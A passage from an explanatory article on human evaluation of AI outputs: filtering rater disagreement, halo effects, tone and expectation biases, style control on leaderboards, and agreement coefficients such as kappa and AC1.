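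In the last step of the collection, NVIDIA changed no ratings and only removed prompts with a wide spread in helpfulness ratings. Agreement rose by 0.085 for helpfulness, by 0.078 for correctness, which follows helpfulness closely, and by 0.041 for coherence. It rose by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which are almost unrelated to helpfulness. This pattern is expected if the improvement comes from the selection itself.

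HelpSteer2's raters also compared the two responses in each pair, using a seven-option scale that ran from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better". Wang and colleagues published these choices later. Agreement on the raw choices was 0.489. Keeping the three most similar choices for each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs that still had a wide spread raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average choice rounded to a tie raised it further, to 0.878. Filtering alone can therefore make moderate agreement look excellent. In the main HelpSteer2 ratings, the rise from 0.465 to 0.706 reflects both filtering and clearer instructions, and their effects can't be separated using the published figures.

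Filtering can improve or worsen the ratings, depending on why raters dissented. Suppose five raters score the rental answer's correctness from 1 to 5 and give it 4, 4, 4, 3 and 1. Only the rater who gave it a 1 looked up when the notice would expire. Keeping the three closest ratings raises the average from 3.2 to 4 and makes agreement perfect, but it removes the only rater who found the mistake. If that rater had instead misread the scale, the same rule would have removed a mistaken rating, and the agreement coefficient would have been the same.

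A separate test suggests that HelpSteer2's ratings are useful. Wang and colleagues trained the same language model as a reward model on different datasets and tested how often it picked the better of two responses. It scored 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2 and 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer, which has more rated responses. But HelpSteer2 also had more raters per response, more varied prompts and responses from better models, so the difference can't be attributed to filtering alone. Training one model on the filtered ratings and another on the unfiltered ones would test the effect of filtering directly.

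Filtering out disputed examples is easier to defend for training than for evaluation. A developer can train a model without them, but an evaluator measuring how often a chatbot is wrong needs them, because raters are most likely to disagree about errors that are easy to miss. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain an obvious error and another 100 contain one that only some raters notice. The true error rate is 15%, but if the evaluator drops the 100 disputed answers, the measured rate is 50 out of 900, or 5.6%.

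An evaluator should report agreement between raters before filtering and state how many ratings each filtering step removed. A qualified person should also examine a sample of the removed ratings. It is safer to exclude raters for failing checks with known answers, or for giving every output the same score, than for disagreeing with the majority.

### What the later datasets changed

HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) added specialist raters, which HelpSteer2 had lacked. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions compared pairs of responses. Raters of science and mathematics answers needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of non-English answers had to be fluent in the language. The dataset has 40,476 pairs, 22% of which involve code.

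The overall rating also moved from the top of the instructions to the bottom, where it is defined as a judgment that takes all the other aspects into account. This makes it more of a summary and less of a first impression. The filtering was much the same as for HelpSteer2's pairs, so the final agreement of 0.890 doesn't show that specialists agree more than other raters do.

The company supplying the raters may also affect the results, judging by the new dataset. Scale AI's raters mostly called one response clearly better, while those from Translated, which handled the languages other than English, more often found the two responses nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, though the prompts in other languages may also have been easier. Anyone comparing languages in this data could easily mistake a difference between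 the two companies' raters for a difference between models.

### Moral judgements in set categories

Disagreement is harder to dismiss as error when raters judge safety. In *Just a strange pic*, a Google study (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), 637 people of varied age, gender and ethnicity each reviewed about 50 AI-generated images. The 1,000 images in the study came from prompts designed to provoke harmful results. Raters scored how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. They also ticked reasons such as "violent", "sexual" or "stereotype", and could add a comment.

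The 5,372 comments show that raters could tick the same box for different reasons. For the prompt "Red paint over man sleeping", 28 raters ticked "violent". Some saw a man covered in blood, while others knew it was meant to be paint but thought it would upset people without the explanation. Some raters judged the prompt as well as the image, although the instructions put the image first. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is."

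Image quality also influenced the harm ratings. One rater described a distorted face as harmless, but another took a similar distortion for a sign of pain. In their comments, raters mentioned fear more than any other emotion, sometimes about images they had marked as not harmful. The form had no category for images that were frightening but broke no rule.

On a scale from 0 to 4, men rated harm to themselves at 0.77 on average and harm to others at 1.13, while women's averages were 0.98 and 1.21. A form that asked only "How harmful is this image?" would leave each rater to decide whose harm to consider, and some of their disagreement would come from the question's ambiguity. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to identify moral reasoning in the comments. Comments about caring for others or about purity, which includes disgust at nudity, were associated with higher harm ratings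 and slightly lower agreement.

The comments don't show how common these ways of thinking are, because raters commented on only about 17% of the images they saw, and a third of the raters never commented. But the study identifies faults that an evaluator can fix. The evaluator can ask separately about harm to the rater and harm to others, and add a question about image quality so that raters can record a distorted face there instead.

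### Whether discipline suppresses useful disagreement

Munir and colleagues make a broader argument against strict control of raters. On many platforms, a client can reject work and refuse to pay for it, and workers can lose access to future tasks if their work is rejected. Workers therefore learn to guess what the client wants and keep their own views to themselves. The review describes the resulting consensus as "manufactured through the refusal to pay for dissent". If this is right, publishing the unfiltered ratings won't reveal the dissenting views, because workers never submitted them.

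The mechanism is plausible, and the review cites studies in which workers describe it. But the review doesn't establish how much honest disagreement is lost, or how that compares with the amount of careless work that discipline prevents. Some unusual ratings don't reflect a real difference in perspective, such as those from the web designers who gave every page a 1 or a 5. The argument is also much stronger for some aspects than for others, because raters from different backgrounds can legitimately differ on whether a joke is offensive, but not on whether the date in the rental answer is right.

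When raters disagree about something that can be checked, someone able to check it should settle the dispute, and the rater who was right should be paid even if outvoted. For offensiveness, clarity or tone, the evaluator should keep every rating from people who pass the attention checks and report how the ratings are spread. If four tenants find an answer about renting clear and a fifth, who is still learning English, does not, the average hides a disagreement that the developer needs to know about.

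## Keeping one impression from affecting every rating

Raters who read carefully may still struggle to judge each aspect separately. A tenant who finds the rental answer pleasant to read might give it a 5 for clarity and then a 5 for correctness without rechecking the clause. This is the halo effect, in which a general impression, or the rating of one aspect, shifts the ratings of other aspects. A bad impression can lower ratings in the same way. If the effect is strong, the evaluator learns little more from four questions than from one.

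### From aviation cadets to chatbots

The psychologist Thorndike (1920) studied how officers rated their men and named the effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on hiring, reports some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, the ratings for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. When eight judges rated the same men, the ratings for general ability as an officer correlated at 0.67 on average with those for flying ability, a very specialised skill. Thorndike thought such correlations were too high to be real. He concluded that judges tended to see a man as generally good or generally inferior, and let that feeling affect their other ratings.

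Later researchers measured the effect in different ways. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 studies and found four measures of halo:

- how strongly the ratings of different aspects correlate
- how few underlying factors can account for all the ratings
- how little a rater's scores for one person vary from aspect to aspect
- how far raters disagree about particular people across all aspects at once

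Two studies could therefore both report "halo" and mean different numbers.

Saal and colleagues also describe a weaker and a stronger version of the effect. In the weaker version, raters use their general impression to fill in what they don't know. In the stronger version, which only an experiment can demonstrate, the impression changes their judgement even when they have all the information they need. The two versions need different remedies. A tenant who trusts the date because the answer sounds competent may only need to see the clause. If the tenant has read the clause and still lets the friendly tone raise the rating for correctness, more information won't help.

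The layout of the form may matter too. Saal and colleagues mention a 1949 report that two traits seemed to correlate more strongly the closer together they were on the page. Shuffling the questions for each output takes almost no effort and at least keeps the same two aspects from always being next to each other.

### Why correlated ratings are not proof

A weakness in Thorndike's argument is that good qualities often do occur together. A better language model will usually write more clearly and get more facts right, so accurate ratings of clarity and correctness should correlate. Psychologists call this real correlation true halo, and the part that raters add illusory halo. HelpSteer2's correlation of 0.94 between correctness and helpfulness could include a good deal of both.

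In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), Kevin Murphy and colleagues argued that researchers had not managed to separate halo error from real correlations between the qualities being rated. They rejected or questioned every main element of the traditional view, including the assumptions that halo is common and always harmful. They proposed that applied researchers stop using halo measures as outcomes, for example to decide which of two rating forms is better.

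In an earlier experiment by Murphy and Reynolds, *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, participants rated videotaped performances. The tapes varied widely in how closely the different aspects of performance were really related, but the correlations between ratings hardly reflected this. Only extreme differences between the tapes produced reliable differences in the ratings. So a high correlation between two ratings is weak evidence of how closely the two qualities are related in the outputs.

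A correlation can also be *lower* than the true one even when a halo effect is present. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* offers this as an explanation for studies that had apparently found the opposite of halo. The reason is that random error pulls correlations down while halo pushes them up. Suppose that clarity and correctness really correlate at 0.80 across a set of answers, and that each has a variance of 1. Each rating also contains random error with a variance of 0.8. Finally, each rater forms a general impression of each answer, unrelated to its quality, which adds the same amount to both ratings and has a variance of 0.2. Then:

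- The two ratings from one rater have a covariance of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0.
- Each rating has a variance of 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.0.
- The correlation is 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.50.

Without the shared impression, the correlation would have been only 0.8 / 1.8 = 0.44. But an evaluator who knew the true figure of 0.80 would conclude from the observed correlation that these raters separate the aspects too sharply.

A better test is to correlate one person's clarity ratings with a different person's correctness ratings. In the same example, one rater's overall impression then no longer enters the covariance, and the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.8 / 2.0 = 0.40. The drop comes entirely from impressions peculiar to one rater. An evaluator with at least two raters per output can make this comparison without collecting new data. However, it will miss impressions that all raters share, because if a confident tone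 raises everyone's ratings, ratings from different people will still rise together.

To detect a shared impression, the evaluator has to change one aspect while keeping another fixed, or measure one of them independently, which takes some care. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 35 people with teaching experience compare 210 pairs of mathematics tutoring conversations, each pair with one led by a person and one by an AI tutor. Raters tended to prefer the AI tutor on every aspect, including conciseness. The shorter conversation had a 74% chance of being picked as more concise when it was the AI tutor's, but only a 40% chance when it was the human's.

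This looks like a halo effect, but the raters saw only the first five turns of each conversation. The length counts seem to cover whole conversations, so the raters could not have known which one finished sooner. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues also found that ratings of their four aspects correlated, and say the cause could be the definitions, the raters' perception, or both.

### Rating aspects one at a time or together

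Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, tested whether seeing several questions at once changes the ratings. Crowdworkers in Japan wrote 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles for a job application. Other crowdworkers rated these texts from 1 to 5 on coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one condition, each task asked about a single aspect, and the tasks for different aspects appeared on different days. In the other, raters answered all five questions together, in random order.

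For each review and aspect, the researchers collected 100 separate ratings and 74 joint ones. For each profile and aspect, they collected 100 of each.

| | Reviews, separately | Reviews, together | Profiles, separately | Profiles, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.64 | 3.64 | 3.43 | 3.45 |
| Variance of a rater's scores across aspects of one text | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Variance of a rater's scores across texts on one aspect | 0.95 | 0.74 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
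| Standard deviation of raters' average scores for a text | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The averages barely changed, so looking only at them would have hidden the effect. But when raters answered all the questions together, their scores for the same text varied less from aspect to aspect, by 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles. Their average scores for each text spread out slightly. A halo effect should produce this pattern, because a rater who likes a text will raise all five scores and one who dislikes it will lower them all.

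A simpler explanation for part of the fall is that raters who saw all the questions gave more 3s and 4s, which also reduced the variance between texts. But that variance fell less, by 21% for reviews and 11% for profiles, so the shift toward the middle of the scale probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

The timing is a bigger problem, because people's ratings of the same thing change from one occasion to the next. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when asked again after a short interval. In Ito and Kashima's separate condition, a rater who felt stricter on Tuesday than on Monday would give two aspects different scores for that reason alone. Raters who scored everything in one sitting had no such gap between ratings. Some of the "lost" variance may therefore have been noise that wasn't worth keeping. Asking raters to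 score the same aspect on two different days would have shown how much of it was noise.

The two conditions also ran one after the other, and many workers took part in both (137 of 549 for reviews and 262 of 589 for profiles). The paper is inconsistent about whether the separate or joint tasks came first, so readers can't tell which ratings might reflect earlier practice. The pay was also low, at 2 cents for a separate rating and 5 cents for all five together. To earn $10 an hour on the joint task, a worker would have had 18 seconds to read each text and score it five times. Hurried raters may well rely more on first impressions than trained raters in a well-funded evaluation would.

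So the experiment is decent evidence that the number of questions on the screen changes how far apart the scores are, but weaker evidence of how much one aspect influences another.

### Correcting for a rater's impression

Ito and Kashima then tried to remove the effect statistically. In their basic model, the score that rater *j* gives text *i* on aspect *m* varies around

*t*<sub>i</sub> + *q*<sub>im</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub> + *c*<sub>m</sub>.

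Here *t* is the general quality of the text, *q* is how much better or worse it is on this aspect, *b* is the rater's leniency, and *c* is how generously people tend to score this aspect. The model has no term for a rater's liking for one text.

The correction replaces *t*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub> with a new term, μ<sub>ij</sub>, which stands for rater *j*'s impression of text *i*. The model assumes this impression is usually close to *t*<sub>i</sub> + *b*<sub>j</sub> but can differ from it, with a variance of 1. If a normally strict rater gives one review a 5 on everything, the rater's impression of that review can now account for some of the high scores, so the model doesn't have to estimate that the review is excellent.

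To test the correction, the researchers estimated each text's quality from the joint ratings of only five to ten people. They ranked the texts by these estimates and compared that ranking with the one based on the average of the 100 separate ratings. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged here over the six group sizes.

| Aspect | Reviews, basic model | Reviews, with impressions | Profiles, basic model | Profiles, with impressions |
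|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Organisation | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Writing style | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Readability | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Overall | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The gain was large for reviews, mostly on the aspects where the basic model had done badly, and close to zero for profiles. A fuller version of the correction added the assumption that a rater's scores are equally variable on every aspect. It did best on general quality, raising the correlation from 0.42 to 0.64 for reviews and from 0.71 to 0.74 for profiles, but it worsened the estimates for some single aspects. On the coherence of profiles, the correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.61.

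These results are also unstable. For the general quality of reviews, the basic model reached 0.64 with seven raters but only 0.31 with ten, although more raters should help. Ito and Kashima compared four versions of their model with one another but not with a plain average of the ratings, which most evaluators would otherwise use. An evaluator should try the plain average first. No correction can supply information that the raters never gathered. If none of them compared the rental answer with the clause, the model will better estimate how convincing "10 May" sounds, but not whether it is correct.

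### Why translation researchers gave up two separate scales

WMT's translation competition once asked raters to score every sentence for adequacy and fluency. Adequacy measured how much of the meaning survived, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Fluency ranged from 1 (incomprehensible) to 5 (flawless English). The competition used both scores because a clumsy translation might still contain all the information.

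Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reported that raters had a hard time separating fluency from adequacy. The two scores correlated so highly that the researchers wondered whether the distinction was false. They also blamed the instructions, which gave no guidance on how to quantify meaning or how many grammatical errors separated a 3 from a 4. Many raters invented their own rules or used the scales to rank the translations.

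The organisers dropped the scales a year later, saying that they were slow to use and produced inconsistent scores. *Further Meta-Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2008) reports that raters needed 26 seconds on average to score a sentence, and that two raters gave the same sentence the same score less than 40% of the time. In the 2008 competition, raters instead ranked up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst, ranked translations of short phrases, and said whether each phrase was acceptable.

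Ranking was simpler, and in 2007 raters had agreed with each other more on rankings than on scores. But none of the new questions separated meaning from fluency, so the organisers had in effect gone back to an overall judgement. A developer could learn that a system ranked third but not whether its translations were inaccurate or just awkward.

The high correlation doesn't prove that the raters were at fault. Machine translation was poor at the time, and bad grammar often destroyed the meaning. One output on a 2007 rating screen began, "The United States is maintained, if the Iraqi people, not food". The original was a question about whether the US could sustain its occupation without providing food and other basic services. Even fully independent raters would have given that output low scores on both scales.

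Later evaluations suggest that the distinction between accuracy and fluency was real and that the method was too crude to capture it. In the RATE experiment, professional translators marked errors before scoring, and their scores showed different strengths for the best machine system and the human translator. However, they had far more time for each segment, and the systems had changed. Today's systems usually produce fluent text even when they get the meaning wrong, so accuracy and fluency differ more often than they did in 2007.

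### Responses to the wrong prompt

The 2023 study by Hosking and colleagues contains a closer test of the halo effect, although its original purpose was to find inattentive raters. In some pairs, one response came from the same model but answered a different prompt. For example, the tenant who asks about notice might get instructions for descaling a kettle, which are correct but useless to the tenant.

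Raters correctly marked such responses as irrelevant and as misrepresenting the request, and correctly did not mark them more often for repetition, refusals or bad formatting. But they did mark them more often as factually incorrect and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. The instructions had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request, and gave the example of a correct but irrelevant response, which should pass on facts and fail on relevance.

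Some of the extra marks for factual errors may have been reasonable. If a summary of one company's results appears under an article about another, a rater might take "the company made a loss" to be about the wrong company. This explanation works less well for self-contradiction, which a rater can judge from the response alone. Raters seem more likely to have formed a low opinion of the response and then expected further faults, as Hosking and colleagues suggest. That opinion affected ratings of factual errors and contradictions, which take effort to check, but not of refusals, which are easy to see.

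A response to the wrong prompt is an extreme case. The experiment shows that a very bad impression can affect ratings of other aspects, but it doesn't show how much a slightly awkward sentence would lower a rating for correctness.

### How a confident tone hides errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models instructions about tone. One instruction was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers who didn't know about the instructions then marked errors in the responses, and the researchers marked a sample themselves. The percentages exclude responses in which the model refused to answer.

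| Wording | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misrepresents the request, crowdworkers | Misrepresents the request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in outputs from models instructed to sound authoritative, although the researchers found the most errors in those outputs. An evaluator who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that this instruction makes a model more accurate.

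The percentages in the researchers' column are based on small numbers. They match 14 factual errors in 57 assertive outputs and 6 in 48 cautious ones, a difference that chance could produce. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so there would be less to get wrong and less to check. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their marks are not a perfect standard. But the main conclusion doesn't require assertive outputs to contain more errors. The crowdworkers reported three times as many errors in the cautious outputs as in the assertive ones, and equal true rates would not explain that gap.

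Complex language did not have the same effect on factual errors, which the crowdworkers reported at nearly the same rate in complex outputs (4.4%) as in simple ones (5.1%). But it seems to have made repetition harder for them to notice. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of the complex outputs and the crowdworkers in only 3.2%, while for simple outputs the figures were 1.7% and 0.3%. The impression that misleads raters differs from one aspect to another, so an evaluator who adjusts for tone can't assume that all the ratings are sound.

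### What raters have heard about the model

An impression can also form before the rater sees any output. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each used one of six GPT or Claude models. Before starting, each person saw a page describing that model, a stronger one or a weaker one. Some people who used GPT-3.5, for example, read that they had GPT-5. The participants then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to an employer and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of initials.

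As intended, people who had read about a stronger model expected it to be more intelligent (5.46 on a scale from 1 to 7) than those who had read about a weaker one (4.79). The gap narrowed after the three tasks but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on the actual model, and the description had no significant effect on it.

The researchers also looked at how much each person's ratings changed during the session. The change was unrelated to how well the person did on the tasks, with standardised coefficients of −0.01 for the model's usefulness and ease of use and 0.11 for its intelligence. It was closely related to whether the model met the person's expectations, with coefficients of 0.47 and 0.50. Morabito and colleagues conclude that such ratings measure expectations at least as much as the model.

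That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Subtracting the first rating from the last measures how far a model beat or missed expectations, so people who said it had exceeded them would be expected to raise their ratings most. Someone who begins at 6 and ends at 6 has a change of zero, however good the work was. The study also used GPT-5 to score the work, and its scores correlated with those of human raters at only 0.30. A measure that noisy will seem unrelated to many things. The remaining gap between the groups is better evidence, because the descriptions were assigned at random.

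Morabito and colleagues extend their warning to public votes like those in Arena. But Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, so its votes are less exposed than customer surveys or ratings inside a product, where everyone knows what they are using. People can still identify a model if they recognise its style. The researchers recommend hiding the model's identity or asking raters beforehand what they expect. Hiding the name takes almost no effort. Asking about expectations adds a few seconds per rater and is useful when raters can't avoid knowing the model, such as in a company trial of a chatbot that managers have already praised.

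### Length, formatting and corrections for style

Longer answers tend to get better ratings, as in the PRISM data, and formatting helped answers win Arena's votes. In the Hosking study, quality scores rose with length until the responses became repetitive. But the answers in these results differed in many ways. A longer answer to the tenant may be better because it also covers email, and headings may help someone find the date. As with true and illusory halo, a correlation with length doesn't show whether raters rewarded the length itself or the added content.

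Leaderboards can try to correct for style when they calculate the ranking. Arena introduced such a correction, which it calls style control, in 2024. To the usual gap between two models' strengths, the corrected formula adds terms for differences in style:

log odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + *w*<sub>1</sub> × (difference in length) + *w*<sub>2</sub> × (difference in headings) + …

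Arena's version includes length, headings, lists and bold type. The calculation uses all the votes to estimate the weights and the models' strengths together, then ranks the models by strength alone. Suppose one chatbot beats another in 60% of votes, which corresponds to log odds of 0.41, and always writes longer answers. If the extra length is estimated to add 0.30 to the log odds, only 0.11 remains for the chatbot's strength. The ranking would then reflect a win rate of about 53% between equally long answers.

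The correction needs no new ratings and removes much of the reward for padding. It also removes some of the credit for useful detail, since the formula treats a paragraph about email the same as a paragraph of filler. A developer could still gain votes through traits that the formula doesn't count, such as flattery or the assertive tone that misled Hosking's crowdworkers. Publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rankings is therefore best. A large difference between a model's two ranks is a reason to read some of its answers, but doesn't by itself show that the model was tuned to game the votes.

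For ratings of a single aspect, the evaluator can test the influence of style directly. If two raters see versions of the rental answer that differ only in whether "10 May" is in bold, any consistent difference in their correctness ratings comes from the formatting. Testing length is harder because adding words usually adds content. One option is to have an expert check the facts, then compare the ratings of long and short answers with the same number of errors.

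### What the remedies cost

Suppose an evaluator wants three people to rate each of 1,000 rental answers on four aspects. Reading an answer takes a minute and each rating ten seconds.

| Remedy | Cost in this example | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None: all four aspects in one pass | 83 hours | – |
| One aspect per pass | 233 hours | A general impression still forms at each reading |
| Different raters for each aspect | 233 hours, plus recruiting and training four groups | Impressions shared by all raters |
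| Checking facts before scoring, at five minutes a check | 83 extra hours with one checker per answer, 250 with three | Halo on aspects other than correctness |
| Planted pairs that differ in one aspect | About 23 extra hours for 90 pairs | Everything: the pairs only measure the effect |

Rating one aspect per pass is expensive because raters have to read each answer four times. Ito and Kashima's study paid 10 cents for five separate ratings and 5 cents for five joint ones. The benefit is also uncertain, because a rater asked only about correctness still notices the tone and may remember the answer from an earlier pass. For most evaluations, the money would probably be better spent on checking the facts properly.

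Using different raters for each aspect takes the same reading time but prevents anyone from carrying a score over from one aspect to the next. It makes most sense when the aspects need different people anyway, as when tenants judge clarity and lawyers judge correctness. Each group also has only one definition to learn. But a low average for correctness might mean either that the answers are wrong or that the lawyers are strict. The evaluator will need some outputs that both groups have rated to find out which.

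For correctness, the most direct remedy is to check the facts claim by claim, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend. Telling raters to check is not enough. The people who marked errors in Hosking's study were told to check and were paid double, yet they reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers did. A stricter form could require raters to write down the earliest leaving date under the clause before scoring. Someone else could also rewrite the answer as a plain list of claims, so that the checker never sees the confident wording. This takes more time but removes almost all of the influence of tone.

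Checking facts can also create a halo effect. A rater who has just found a wrong date may become irritated and mark the answer down for clarity as well. If the same person rates both accuracy and clarity, they should therefore rate clarity first. Having different people rate clarity, without seeing the fact checker's findings, is safer still.

Evaluators can use planted pairs to check whether these precautions are necessary. The evaluator takes an existing answer, changes one thing and gives the two versions to different raters. Correcting "10 May" to "31 May" should raise the correctness rating without changing the clarity rating. Rewriting the answer in a hesitant tone, with the same date, should not change the correctness rating. If the difference between the two versions' ratings typically varies by about one point from pair to pair, 90 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting an average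 shift of 0.3 points. Writing 90 variants at ten minutes each takes 15 hours, and collecting three ratings of each adds 7.5 hours.

Evaluators should use the pairs to judge the form and its instructions, not to single out raters. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, found that a rater's halo errors were very unstable when the people or behaviour being rated changed, with stability coefficients of only about 0.2. A rater who let tone affect the other ratings of one answer may well rate the next one properly. If clarity ratings in the pairs rise by half a point whenever the date is right, the evaluator knows which two questions to give to different people and can leave the other two together.

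## Measuring agreement and correcting for differences between raters

Raters who judge each aspect separately can still disagree with each other. Evaluators usually summarise their agreement on each aspect with a single number, called an agreement coefficient. This number depends on the formula and on how common each rating is, so a low value doesn't always mean that the raters did badly.

### Four common coefficients

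The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs to which two raters give the same rating. It looks too good when one answer is much more common than the others. Two raters who each tick "safe" for a random 95% of outputs will agree on about 90% of them without reading a word. Most coefficients therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

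A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category. If one rater says yes to 10% of outputs and the other to 20%, then by chance they would both say yes to 2% of outputs and both say no to 72%, so chance agreement is 74%.

On a five-point scale, kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Quadratic weighted kappa instead squares the gap between two ratings, so a four-point gap counts 16 times as much as a one-point gap:

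weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the raters) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha also compares observed with expected disagreement. It works for any number of raters, for categories or scales, and when some ratings are missing. When two raters sort every output into categories, alpha is nearly identical to Cohen's kappa. They differ slightly because kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category, while alpha pools all the ratings. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) treats the two as identical in this case.

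Gwet's AC1 uses the same general formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. On a yes-or-no aspect where raters say yes to an average share *p* of outputs, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2*p*(1 − *p*). With more categories, *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) adds up *p*(1 − *p*) over all of them and divides by the number of categories minus one. AC2 is a weighted version for ordered scales.

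| Coefficient | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories with no order | Unstable when one category is very common |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Two raters, an ordered scale | The same, and small gaps hardly count |
| Krippendorff's alpha | More than two raters, or outputs that only some of them rated | Depends on how the evaluator measures distance |
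| Gwet's AC1 | One category so common that kappa is hard to interpret | Can be high even if raters never find the same faults |

The choice of agreement statistic can greatly change the result. Suppose one lawyer rates four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter lawyer rates them 4, 3, 2 and 1. The ratings correlate perfectly, weighted kappa is 0.71, and ordinary kappa is −0.23 because the lawyers never give the same rating. The lawyers rank the answers identically, but with a pass mark of 4, the first would pass two answers and the stricter one would pass only one.

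### Rare faults and ceiling effects

Suppose two raters check 100 outputs for incoherence. Both say no to 94 outputs, and each flags 3 that the other does not. Raw agreement is 94%. Each rater says no to 97% of the outputs, so kappa puts chance agreement at 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418, slightly more than the raters achieved:

kappa = (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = −0.03

AC1 puts chance agreement at only 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0582:

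AC1 = (0.94 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582) = 0.94

The same ratings therefore look worthless by one coefficient and excellent by the other. Two variations show why:

| Case | Both say yes | Only one says yes | Both say no | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence, as above | 0 | 6 | 94 | 94% | −0.03 | 0.94 |
| Incoherence, with three shared flags | 3 | 6 | 91 | 94% | 0.47 | 0.93 |
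| A fault in half the outputs | 47 | 6 | 47 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

In the second row, the raters find three of the same faults. Kappa rises sharply, but AC1 falls slightly. An AC1 of 0.94 therefore does not show that raters can recognise incoherence. In the third row, the raters disagree about as many outputs as in the first, yet kappa is 0.88. A reader who compared these two rows by kappa alone would think that the raters had understood one aspect and not the other.

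Statisticians disagree about whether AC1 solves this problem. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. They recommend AC1 for skewed ratings and small samples. The paper also cites Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 rests on a different model of chance, so replacing kappa with AC1 measures something different rather than correcting kappa. The table supports this objection. AC1 is a reasonable summary of how often raters give the same answer, but a poor measure of whether they find the same rare faults.

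Publishing the counts and having someone reread the six flagged outputs is more useful, and the rereading takes a few minutes. If all six were incoherent and each of the two raters had found a random three, the chance of no overlap would be only 1 in 20. So some of the flags are probably mistakes, or the raters understand incoherence differently. To learn how many faults each rater catches, the evaluator needs more faulty outputs, and can create them by damaging good ones if necessary.

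Kappa can be zero in real data too, even when raters agree on almost every item. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people checked samples of a system's output, most of which was correct. Kappa was 0.000 wherever one of them had given every item the same answer, because observed agreement then equals chance agreement, however often the other person gives that answer. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) lists a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although raters agreed on 13 of the 14 AI models for the first and all 14 for the second. If every model got the same score on the second attribute, the formula gives 0 divided by 0, so the published zero is presumably a convention.

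Ceiling effects cause the same problem on rating scales. The low agreement on coherence in HelpSteer2 may be one example. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes two raters whose weighted kappa was negative on aspects where nearly all the ratings were the same, but 0.85 on another measure where the values were well spread. Floor effects are similar. The ten experts who rated generated videos for Zhou and colleagues had a weighted kappa of 0.91 for text legibility but 0.32 for musical pitch, on which nearly every video did badly.

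Skewed ratings don't explain every case of low agreement, however. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed ratings of news summaries on four aspects, each scored from 1 to 7. Among 371 summaries with two raters, weighted kappa was 0.50 for factual accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.58) and 0.31 for coherence (0.21 to 0.40). They attribute the low values to the large number of 7s, but 22.6% of the paired ratings for factual accuracy differed by more than a point.

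The instructions probably caused some of these gaps. A summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could get at most a 5. If one rater noticed an invented detail and the other missed it and gave a 7, their scores would be at least two points apart. The cap makes sense if small inventions matter, but it makes a single oversight look like a serious disagreement.

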